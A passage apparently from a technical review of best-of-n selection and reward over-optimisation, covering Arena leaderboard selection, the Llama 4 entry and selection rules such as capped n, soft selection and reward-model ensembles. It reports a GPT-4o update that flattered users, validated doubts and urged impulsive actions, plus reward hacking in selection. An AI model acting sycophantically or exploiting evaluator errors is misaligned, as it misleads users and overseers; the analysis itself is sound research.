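Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is noise. Arena is right, since the 17-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors if the intervals are the usual 95% ones. But noise is compatible with Singh and colleagues' argument, because a provider that publishes the higher of two noisy scores gains from it. The gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably preferred one of them.

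### How large the advantage is

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but their paper gives inconsistent results. A summary box reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. If the versions' scores were normally distributed, the first gain would require a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Arena objects that the original plot drew numbers from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, which determined the result. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, makes the same objection.

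Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports this. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points by chance.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count. Luck alone adds perhaps 10 or 15 points with that many votes, and more with fewer. A gain of 50 points requires real differences in how much voters like the versions. Arena sees this as a benefit because the site helps providers find their best model. It is a benefit only to the extent that votes reflect what users need, and part of any such gain may come from style.

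Arena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If Arena pools old and new votes, an 11-point gain from 3,000 test votes falls to 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1 point after 30,000. Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 votes after release, but only if more than 10 models were being tested at once. It also said that any provider may test as many versions as the site has room for.

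Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every tested model's score permanently and to limit how many models a provider can test at once, for example to three. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the incentive to test dozens of models and publish only the best. If Arena published every score, providers could still choose their luckiest version, but readers could see how many versions a provider had tested and allow for that.

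### The Llama 4 entry

Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick cited a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the model Meta released for download. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

The operators then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. According to The Decoder (2025), its answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. AINews reports that when the site scored the downloadable version, that version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More votes on the experimental version could not have revealed this, because the two models behaved differently. The experimental version was customised through training as well as selection,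 and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed to its score of 1417.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* as he was leaving the company that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's account of the interview, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Choosing a different model for each benchmark misleads even if every score is accurate. If 27 versions are equally good overall but have independent strengths on each benchmark, the best score on each will be about two standard deviations above the typical version's, and probably no single version can match the full set.

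### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to an updated version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two mistakes, one in training and one in the decision to release. In training, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the post does not measure each change's contribution.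 An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

After training the candidate, OpenAI had to choose between it and the version already in use. Most of the evidence favoured the candidate. Its results on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. An A/B test compares versions by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product.

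The contrary evidence came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who talk to each model before launch. Some said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

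OpenAI was choosing between only two versions (n = 2), so the luck of a large search cannot explain the mistake. The more likely cause is an error that training and testing shared. Training rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the trial counted thumbs-up clicks among its measures. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the trait that training had strengthened was likely to raise scores in the trial too. A larger trial would have made OpenAI more certain of the wrong conclusion, because the same bias would have remained.

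Either mistake could have been harmless without the other. If OpenAI had acted on the testers' doubts, the update would not have reached the public, even with the same training. OpenAI would also have had a better model to release under the same rule if the rewards had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI announced changes to both stages. For training, it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy. For releases, it said it would:

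- add tests for sycophancy to the process;
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when they are hard to quantify and the A/B results look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

The rule on blocking launches is the most direct response to the April decision, because it lets a vague objection from a few experts outweigh a favourable score. It could also block good updates if testers often feel uneasy about them. Neither post reports how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well.

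## Selection rules that limit over-optimisation

A developer who has only an imperfect evaluator can change how the system uses its scores. The alternatives to plain best-of-n either limit n or sometimes select an answer that doesn't have the highest score. Most of them have a setting that needs tuning, and all of them can select worse answers than plain best-of-n when the evaluator is reliable.

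### Capping n

The simplest remedy is to find the n at which true quality peaks and go no higher. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, does this in four steps.

1. Collect answers from the base model and give each one a proxy score and a true-quality label. The labels can come from a judge that is too expensive to run on every question.
2. Replace each proxy score with its quantile, which gives an estimate of the quality curve Q(u).
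3. Find the n at which V(n) stops rising, by solving ∫ Q(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.
4. Round n to a whole number.

In the earlier worked example, the evaluator ranks answers perfectly up to the 95th percentile, and the top 5% of answers are worth only 0.2. The solution is about 4.65, which rounds to 5, the peak in the table.

HedgeTune assumes that V(n) has at most one turning point. Some quality curves have more, and for those the n it finds may be at a minor peak or even a low point. Computing V(n) for every n up to the size of the labelled pool avoids this problem and takes little computing. Sampling error is harder to avoid. The n that performs best on one set of prompts looks better on those prompts than it really is, for the same reason that the best of 27 model versions does.

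Gui and colleagues therefore used one half of the data to choose the cap on n and the other half to measure its effect, then swapped the halves. They set a cap only if the top four of 32 answers were worse than average in the first half, and otherwise left n at 32. Over all 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, the caps raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.85 percentage points. On the six combinations where the top answers really were worse than average, the gain was 9.2 points. Averaged over all 65 combinations, those six gains alone come to 0.85 points, so the caps made practically no difference elsewhere.

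When labels are available, this method takes about as little work as any protection against over-optimisation. It cannot be used without labels, and it gives no assurance about any n larger than the labelled pool.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws the returned answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. If the n answers have scores s₁ to sₙ, the probability of returning answer i is

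exp(λ·sᵢ) / (exp(λ·s₁) + … + exp(λ·sₙ)).

At λ = 0 all the answers are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule turns into ordinary best-of-n. The four pendulum answers had proxy scores of 1, 4, 7 and 8 and true qualities of 0, 6, 9 and 4.

| λ | Chance of returning the best answer | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 4.75 |
| 0.4 | 35% | 5.82 |
| 1 | 27% | 5.35 |
| 2 | 12% | 4.60 |
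| No limit (best-of-4) | 0% | 4.00 |

Raising λ makes the rule more likely to return high-scoring answers. This helps as long as score and quality are positively correlated among the answers the rule currently returns. Khalaf and colleagues prove that the covariance between the two is zero at the best λ, and HedgeTune finds that λ from the same labelled data.

Unlike best-of-n, the rule depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. This is a problem with reward models, whose scores may be spread widely on one prompt and narrowly on another. Using ranks instead of scores avoids this.

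Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection on their 60,000 summaries with a built-in defect. When the defect covered the top 5% of scores, soft selection with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n, starting at about 50 samples. They then tried small reward models trained on a gold model's preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. In cases where quality under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, soft selection reached the same peak and stayed there. Where the reward model disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the reward model.

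However, the 10% gain is relative to best-of-n at the same n. A developer with the labels to tune λ could instead have used them to choose a smaller n.

### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many samples. The winner's quantile u then has density (μu + 1)·e^(μ(u−1)).

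Best-of-Poisson uses a Poisson distribution to approximate the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. That solution multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by exp(λ × score) and rescales. Nobody can sample from it directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. If the scores are ranks, Best-of-Poisson comes very close to it. At the same average rank, its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats larger than the ideal solution's.

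Best-of-Poisson does not prevent over-optimisation by itself, since quality can still rise and then fall as μ grows. It also can't achieve higher average quality than the best fixed n, because each run is a best-of-n run with n drawn at random, so its average quality is a weighted average of the V(n) values.

The same limit applies to soft best-of-n if the scores are ranks and the pool of answers is very large. The quantile u of the selected answer then has density λe^(λu)/(e^λ − 1). Expanding the exponential as a power series shows that this is a weighted average of the best-of-m densities m·u^(m−1), with weights from a Poisson distribution for m that excludes zero. Soft selection on ranks is therefore best-of-m with a random m, and a developer who knows the best m does at least as well by using it every time.

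Measurements are consistent with this. Gui and colleagues compared their caps with rank-based soft selection. On the six bad combinations, the caps gained 9.24 percentage points and soft selection gained 9.16. Over all 65 combinations, soft selection gained 0.68 points, against 0.85 for the caps. That difference is within sampling error, but taken at face value it means that soft selection lost about 0.2 points on the 59 combinations where best-of-32 was working.

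### Voting among the top scorers

When answers are short enough to check whether they match, a system can keep the k highest-scoring of n samples and return the most common final answer among them. With k = 1 this is best-of-n, and with k = n it is a plain majority vote. The method needs labels only to choose k. When Cobbe and colleagues tried it on school mathematics, it worked best with the top three to five of 100 samples voting, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

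One overrated answer cannot win such a vote unless others among the top scorers agree with it. If each of the top five answers has a 60% chance of being right and no two wrong answers are ever the same, the vote is right 93% of the time. This falls to 68% if all the wrong answers are the same. If each answer has only a 40% chance and the wrong ones all agree, voting lowers the success rate to 32%. The rule therefore protects well against scattered errors but poorly against a common misconception that the evaluator shares.

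### How well any rule could do

Huang and colleagues ask what the best possible selection rule could achieve with a given base model and evaluator. They compare the rule with some better way of answering, π*, such as a model that gives only correct answers. Two quantities determine how hard π* is to match.

The first is coverage, a measure of how often the base model already writes the answers that π* would give. The coverage coefficient is

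C = average over π*'s answers of (probability under π* / probability under the base model).

A small C means good coverage. If the base model is right 2% of the time, and π* gives the same right answers in the same proportions but never gives a wrong one, then each right answer is 50 times as likely under π* as under the base model, so C = 50.

The second quantity is the evaluator's error, ε², the average squared difference between proxy score and true quality over the base model's own answers. This average can be small even when the errors on rare answers are large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on π*'s answers is at most √(C·ε²), and it can reach that bound. Suppose the base model is right 1% of the time, so C = 100, and ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator could then be off by 0.5 on every right answer and exact on all the others, with an average squared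 error of only 0.0025.

No selection rule can fully escape this problem. For any rule, and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, Huang and colleagues prove that there is a case in which the rule falls short of π* by at least

¼ · √(C·ε²).

With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.125. Halving the evaluator's error halves the limit, as does using a base model that writes good answers four times as often.

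The limit describes a worst case. An evaluator that overrates every answer by exactly 0.05 has the same ε but ranks all the answers correctly, so best-of-n would always pick the best of the n answers.

### Why best-of-n loses ground at large n

Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times likelier than before, so the average error on the answers it returns can grow like √(n·ε²). With ε = 0.05, this is 0.1 at n = 4, 0.4 at n = 64 and 1 at n = 400, which is the whole scale. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the scores, the shortfall that Huang and colleagues prove for best-of-n is at most

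C/n + √(n·ε²).

The first term is the risk that no good answer is among the samples, and it falls as n grows. The second is the harm from the evaluator's errors, which rises with n. The developer therefore can't use n to reduce one without increasing the other. At the best n, the sum of the two terms is about the cube root of C·ε², while the limit for any rule is about the square root of C·ε². If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best n is about 100, the cube root is 0.1 and the square root is about 0.03.

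A tighter proof would not close this gap in general, because Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n falls this far short whatever n the developer chooses. In their construction for large n, the evaluator overrates answers that the base model rarely writes.

Best-of-n does much better if π* makes no single answer vastly likelier than the base model does. It then performs nearly as well as any selection rule can, as long as the developer picks the right n. Tasks where an answer is either right or wrong meet the condition on π*, because the ideal π* makes every right answer likelier by the same factor.

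### The pessimistic rule

Huang and colleagues' own rule, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs that n does in best-of-n. The number of samples N controls only how thoroughly the system searches. A second setting, β, controls how far it trusts high scores. The rule aims for the distribution of answers with the highest value of

average proxy score − β × (χ² divergence from the base model).

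The χ² divergence of a distribution is (C − 1)/2, where C is its own coverage coefficient. The penalty therefore grows with the same quantity that limits how wrong the evaluator can be about the chosen answers. In the solution, each answer's probability is its probability under the base model times the weight

w = max(0, score − c) / β,

where c is a cut-off that makes the average weight equal to 1. Answers below the cut-off get no weight, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. (With a KL penalty it would rise exponentially.)

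The system turns these weights into a choice by rejection sampling:

1. Draw N answers, score them, and find the cut-off c at which their average weight is 1.
2. Work out M, the weight that an answer with the highest possible score would get.
3. Draw a fresh batch of N answers and go through them in order, accepting each one with probability w/M. (In the experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the first batch to save computing.)
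4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one more random draw.

Suppose the base model gives only the four pendulum answers, each a quarter of the time, and the highest possible score is 10. With β = 2, the cut-off is 3.67. The system always rejects "Yes, it does.", which scores 1. It accepts the other three with probabilities of 5%, 53% and 68%, from lowest score to highest, and needs about three draws on average. The average true quality is 6.2, compared with 4 for best-of-4.

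The system stops at the first accepted answer, so an overrated answer among thousands of later samples cannot replace it. A larger N brings the output closer to the intended distribution, which does not depend on N. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β and enough samples, the shortfall stays below a bound that does not grow with N. Quality may still fall slightly as N grows if the shortfall was initially below the bound.

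With the right β, the shortfall is at most a constant times √(C·ε²), which matches the limit for any rule. The right β depends on C and ε, and a developer seldom knows either. But even a developer who knew both could not make best-of-n match the limit in every case. The rule also needs more samples than best-of-n. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, it needs around 300 rather than around 100, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

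The straight-line weights can also reduce the number of samples needed. They can make an answer more likely by a factor of at most roughly the score range divided by β, and the number of samples grows with that limit. If the ratio is 10, tens of samples are enough, whereas exponential weights could require more than 20,000.

### Tests on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule on GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, using four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They generated 20,000 answers to each question and drew smaller samples from them. On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, OASST, the rule's accuracy rose and then levelled off, while best-of-n's accuracy fell at large n.

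The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer from the base model, Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimistic | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST (1.4 billion) | +0.9 | −5.6 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.6 | +4.1 | +18.4 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.0 | +12.1 | +41.5 | +41.7 |
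| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +12.4 | +13.1 | +26.7 | +21.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 on MATH, so the only clear difference is in the first row on GSM8K. There, the pessimistic rule kept results roughly unchanged instead of making them worse, but it did not make a weak evaluator useful. With the reward models that worked well on GSM8K, the pessimistic rule did not measurably worsen results.

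The comparison gives the pessimistic rule an advantage, because the table uses the best β but keeps n fixed at 8,192. Choosing the best n for each reward model would have raised the best-of-n figures, at least in the first row. Huang and colleagues expected small differences because these answers are either right or wrong, in which case a well-tuned best-of-n should be close to optimal. They expect a larger advantage on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as proofs marked for their reasoning, but did not test this.

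### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The pessimistic rule gives two answers with the same score the same weight, even if one is ordinary and the other is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call the rule overly conservative in practice. It limits the weight of all high-scoring answers, including good ones that are only slightly unusual. Their alternative lowers each answer's score according to how unfamiliar the answer is.

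One method measures unfamiliarity by training a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce the internal activations that the reward model computes partway through reading an answer. The predictor is trained on ordinary answers from the base model, so it does well on similar text and badly on strange text. For each candidate, the system subtracts a multiple of the predictor's squared error from the proxy score, then returns the candidate with the highest result. Training the predictor requires prompts but no labels, and using it adds roughly one more scoring pass per answer.

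Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K training questions and tested it with Llama-3.2-3B as the base model and OASST as the reward model. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them outside mathematics.

| Accuracy at n = 512 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
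| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the combined rule reached 82.6% at its best n, against 79.3% for the reward model at its own best n. Few of the other rules have a measured advantage over a well-chosen cap on n, as this one does with its gain of 3.3 percentage points. (Yu and colleagues report gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, but these are relative changes, and the second compares the combined rule at its best n with the reward model at its worst.) The combined rule's accuracy still fell by 1.5 points between its best n and n = 512, so the penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not fully remove it.

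The last row shows that on both harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining the two. Almost any other way of choosing looks good next to a reward model this poor. The main results all use the OASST reward model, so they don't show how much the penalty harms selection when the reward model is reliable and the best answer is unusual.

Some of the gain may also come from format. The prompt asked for the final number on a marked last line. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution without this line first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the missing line probably made the solution look unfamiliar.

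Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's activations more accurately but led to worse choices, apparently because they could also reproduce the activations for strange answers. Predicting the outputs of a random network instead, a common way to detect novelty in reinforcement learning, helped much less. At its best setting, this method reached 74.9% at n = 512, compared with 81.0% for predicting the reward model's activations in the same test.

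### Adjusting to the shape of the scores

Optimistic selection wastes less when errors have light tails, and pessimistic selection is safer when they have heavy ones. Best-of-Tails, proposed by Hsu, Lei and Chen in 2026, is meant to distinguish the two cases using only the scores. According to Gui and colleagues' description, the rule normalises the scores and applies the Hill estimator, which measures how heavy a tail is from the spacing of the largest values. It then uses the result to set how optimistic or pessimistic the selection is, on a scale defined by the Tsallis divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence and, up to a constant factor, the χ² divergence.

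This is attractive because the developer needs no labels, but the tail of the scores may not resemble the tail of the errors. Two evaluators could produce the same list of scores even if one gave its highest score to the best answer and the other gave it to the worst. Anything computed from the scores alone would be identical for both.

Gui and colleagues ran a test of this kind, using the spread of the top scores to predict when a cap on n would help. Ranking cases by this spread put a case that needed a cap above one that didn't only 36% of the time, worse than guessing, while their label-based measure did so 98% of the time. Their data lacked the information needed to run Best-of-Tails or the pessimistic rule, so neither has a result on the same 65 combinations.

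### When the aim is to win comparisons

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-n more favourably because they evaluate it against a different goal. Block also worked on the pessimistic rule and the familiarity penalty, so he is partly revising his own conclusions. They measure a rule by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which the returned answer is truly better than a random answer from the base model, with ties counting half. They also use pairwise comparisons to measure the evaluator's error, which is the share of random pairs it orders wrongly.

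On this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any rule can be in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor. But choosing too large an n still does harm. The bound on the shortfall includes a term that grows with the product of n and the share of misordered pairs, so a 1% error rate could matter a great deal by n = 64.

Sriraman and Block propose a simple rule for developers who want to raise the number of samples safely. The rule draws N answers and returns one at random from the top N/M. With N = 64 and M = 16, it picks at random among the four highest scorers. However large N is, no answer becomes more than about M times likelier, so the harm from the evaluator's errors stays bounded. They also prove that in some cases this rule's win rate falls short by far less than the pessimistic rule's. M still needs tuning, and they expect best-of-n to stay dominant wherever a developer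 can choose n.

The two conclusions about best-of-n are compatible because rare answers can affect average quality far more than win rate. Suppose 1% of a base model's answers are worth 100 points and the rest are spread between 0 and 1. A rule that always returns the best of the ordinary answers has an average quality of 1 and a win rate of 99%. A rule that always finds one of the rare answers has an average quality of 100 and a win rate of 99.5%. Huang and colleagues' proof that best-of-n can fall short relies on rare answers of this sort, where a mistake greatly lowers average quality but barely changes the win rate.

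The papers also make different assumptions about the evaluator. Doubling every score keeps every pair in the same order but can make the squared error very large. Conversely, an evaluator can have a tiny squared error and still misorder many pairs if most answers are almost equally good.

When answers are only right or wrong, the two analyses no longer disagree. The win rate is then ½ + (accuracy − base accuracy)/2, so it rises with accuracy, and both analyses favour best-of-n with a tuned n. For other tasks, the choice of measure depends on the consequences of a bad answer. Win rate suits a chatbot whose users compare styles, but it is a poor measure for medical advice because a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as a single loss.

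### Selection in robot control

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested soft selection on a simulated robot arm. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The robot followed the chosen sequence for five control steps, then the process repeated. The researchers put errors into the simulator that did the scoring but not into the one in which the robot moved. They ran 60 tasks ten times each.

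| Error in the scoring simulator | Best-of-75: tasks completed safely | Soft selection: tasks completed safely | Best-of-75: runs with a violation | Soft selection: runs with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Object positions off by about 10 cm | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

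Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely and violated a safety constraint in 10.3% of runs. Best-of-75 was still better than no selection on average, though the rate of safe completion fell at large n in some groups of tasks.

The gains from soft selection are modest and uncertain. A difference of four points between two sets of 600 runs is about one and a half standard errors if the runs are independent. The experimenters also tried four settings on the same tasks, and each soft-selection figure comes from the better ones, which exaggerates the gains. The best setting differed between the three kinds of simulator error, so a developer who did not know how the simulator was wrong could not have picked it in advance.

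Khattar and colleagues also examined a stricter rule, which discards every candidate that the simulator predicts to be unsafe and takes the best of the rest. In recorded decisions made with noisy object positions, this rule would have chosen an action that was actually unsafe 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. The filter cannot catch unsafe actions that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe, and a larger search finds more of them.

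### What each rule costs when the evaluator is good

The table compares the rules using the worked example in which the evaluator breaks at the 95th percentile. It shows how each rule performs at the setting that works best with that evaluator, and how the same setting performs with a flawless one. Scores are equal to ranks, and the last three rules draw on a very large pool of answers.

| Rule | True quality, broken evaluator | True quality, flawless evaluator |
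| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-64 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Best-of-5 (capped n) | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Best-of-Poisson, 5.5 samples on average | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Soft selection, λ = 5.5 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Random choice from the top 28% | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Each safeguard lowers quality by 0.12 to 0.16 if it turns out to be unnecessary. Choosing at random from the top 28% does best here because the defect lies at the very top of the ranking, and this rule is no more likely to pick the topmost answers than the others it keeps. A different defect could change the order of the safeguards. The extra samples also add little quality, since ordinary best-of-6 with a flawless evaluator would match the last row.

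The safeguard is worth having only if the evaluator is likely enough to be broken. Compared with best-of-64, the random choice from the top 28% gains 0.49 if the evaluator is broken and loses 0.12 if it is flawless. It is therefore better on average if the chance of a break like this one is above about 20%. For best-of-5, the threshold is about 26%.

With labels, a developer can see when the evaluator is good and relax the rule. This is why the held-out caps did almost no harm on the 59 sound combinations, apart from the added labelling work, and why the pessimistic rule with a tuned β did about as well as best-of-n under the better reward models. Voting among the top scorers and the familiarity penalty both use information beyond the ranking, so the table can't include them. Either can reject a correct answer that few other samples resemble, and the correct answer to a hard problem may well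 be one of these.

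## Improving and testing the evaluator

Limiting selection always loses some of the benefit of a good evaluator. A developer can instead try to reduce the evaluator's errors by combining several evaluators, correcting a known bias or using a judge that reasons before it grades. The improved evaluator will still make mistakes. A benchmark score gives only a rough idea of how much they matter under selection, and a test on the base model's own answers is more informative.

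### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble is a group of evaluators that score the same answers. If their errors differ, an answer that fools one of them will probably not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons and varied only the random seed, which changes the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They tried three ways of turning five scores into one:

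- take the mean;
- take the lowest score;
- take the mean and subtract λ times the variance of the five scores, which penalises answers on which the members disagree.

Suppose an ensemble of five evaluators scores two answers. The first answer gets 9, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the second gets 4 from every evaluator. The first ranks higher by mean score, 4.2 to 4, but the second ranks higher by lowest score, 4 to 3. The second also ranks higher if we subtract λ times the variance from the mean, with λ = 0.5, because the first answer's score falls to 1.3 and the second's stays at 4.

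Coste and colleagues used open models and followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The base model had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the members of the main ensemble had 44 million each. People often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, so Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the experiment. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500.

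The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher (70% in the abstract) with flipped labels. Quality did not decline with the lowest-score and variance rules, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy, because a large overestimate by one member can still raise an average.

These percentages may overstate how much ensembles help in practice. They compare results at n = 12,500, where over-optimisation would already have lowered the score of a single reward model trained on noisy labels. Capping n would have recovered part of that loss. The percentages also depend on where the gold score's zero point is set, so a 75% higher score doesn't mean the answers were 75% better.

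### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether five reward models differ enough to correct one another's errors. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each, using different seeds. They could then compare ensembles built from one pretrained model, like those of Coste and colleagues, with ensembles built from five.

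The largest reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons of Reddit summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when choosing from the same 16 summaries, two reward models built from different pretrained models picked the same one 40% of the time, and two built from the same pretrained model did so 57% of the time.

When a reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points higher than a random summary. The gain was 1.96 points when measured with reward models that shared its pretraining, and 1.68 points with independently pretrained ones. About a ninth of the apparent gain therefore disappeared in the first case and about a quarter in the second. Even 1.68 may be too high, because it includes any error that all the reward models share.

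The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected answer above one from the base model.

| Evaluator | Summaries, best-of-64 | Assistant replies, best-of-32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five from one pretrained model | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean of five from five pretrained models | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the grading with PaLM 2, a general model that had not been trained on them. Single reward models again did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. The advantage of varied pretraining was significant for summaries but not for assistant replies.

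In these tests the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the lowest-score rule was generally worse. The mean failed in the earlier experiment, but that experiment used 12,500 samples rather than 64, which gave an answer that one member scores too highly far more chances to turn up. Reward-model scores also have no fixed zero, so one member may score every answer to a prompt lower than the other members do. Under the lowest-score rule, that member alone then decides the choice. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a training term that pulls scores towards zero.

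An ensemble helps less when its members share more of their error. Let quality and each member's error be normal with variance 1, and let a fraction ρ of the error variance be common to all members. The mean of k members' scores then has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

| Shared part of the error | Best-of-64 quality, one member | Mean of 5 | Mean of unlimited members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
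| None | 1.66 | 2.14 | 2.34 |
| 50% | 1.66 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| 80% | 1.66 | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| All | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

When the members of an ensemble share half or more of their error, five members provide most of the benefit an ensemble can give. Adding more members doesn't reduce the shared error. Taking the lowest score doesn't either, because when every member overrates an answer, even the lowest score is too high.

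Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors when they trained models against the ensembles. About 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the model's replies were. Summaries doubled in length. These results come from training, whereas selection can only choose from what the base model writes. But if 8% of a base model's answers were lists, 64 samples would include at least one list 99.5% of the time, so an ensemble that favored lists would nearly always have one to choose.

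Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one large network and differ only in small added parts, and methods that average the weights of several reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that in two early methods of this sort, all the members start from the same pretrained model, so they lack the variety that helped most with summaries.

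### Correcting for length and style

A developer who knows that an evaluator overrates long answers can try to subtract the effect. The simplest method is to fit a straight line to score against length and rank the answers by how far their scores lie above it. But this also removes any credit that longer answers deserve.

In the earlier example, the score is q + bL, where q is substance and L is length. If longer answers really do tend to have more substance, with a correlation of 0.5, the fitted line has a slope of b + 0.5. Subtracting it leaves q − 0.5L, which penalises length. With this corrected score, best-of-16 gains 1.53 standard deviations of substance for any b. Without the correction, it gains 1.34 if b = 2 but 1.74 if b = 0.2. The gains are equal at b = 1, so the correction reduces the gain when the original bias is weaker than that.

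Changing an answer's length without changing its content, and measuring how the score changes, gives a better estimate of b. In the example, subtracting only this amount would leave q. In practice, padding may lower an answer's quality, and the evaluator may treat padding differently from the extra length of a naturally longer answer.

Developers can also correct the training data, for example by balancing the comparisons so that longer answers don't win more often. Such corrections can overshoot, as they apparently did in the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested on padded mathematics answers. Developers should therefore test a corrected evaluator both on pairs where the longer answer is better and on pairs where it is worse.

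Some failures that look like style problems have nothing to do with length. When Gui and colleagues used the Tulu-3 8B reward model to score mathematics answers in an unusual format, accuracy fell at large n. The highest-scoring 1% of answers were less likely than the rest to mark a final answer. They were also about 3% shorter, so a length penalty would have favoured them even more.

### Running the tests and reading the answer

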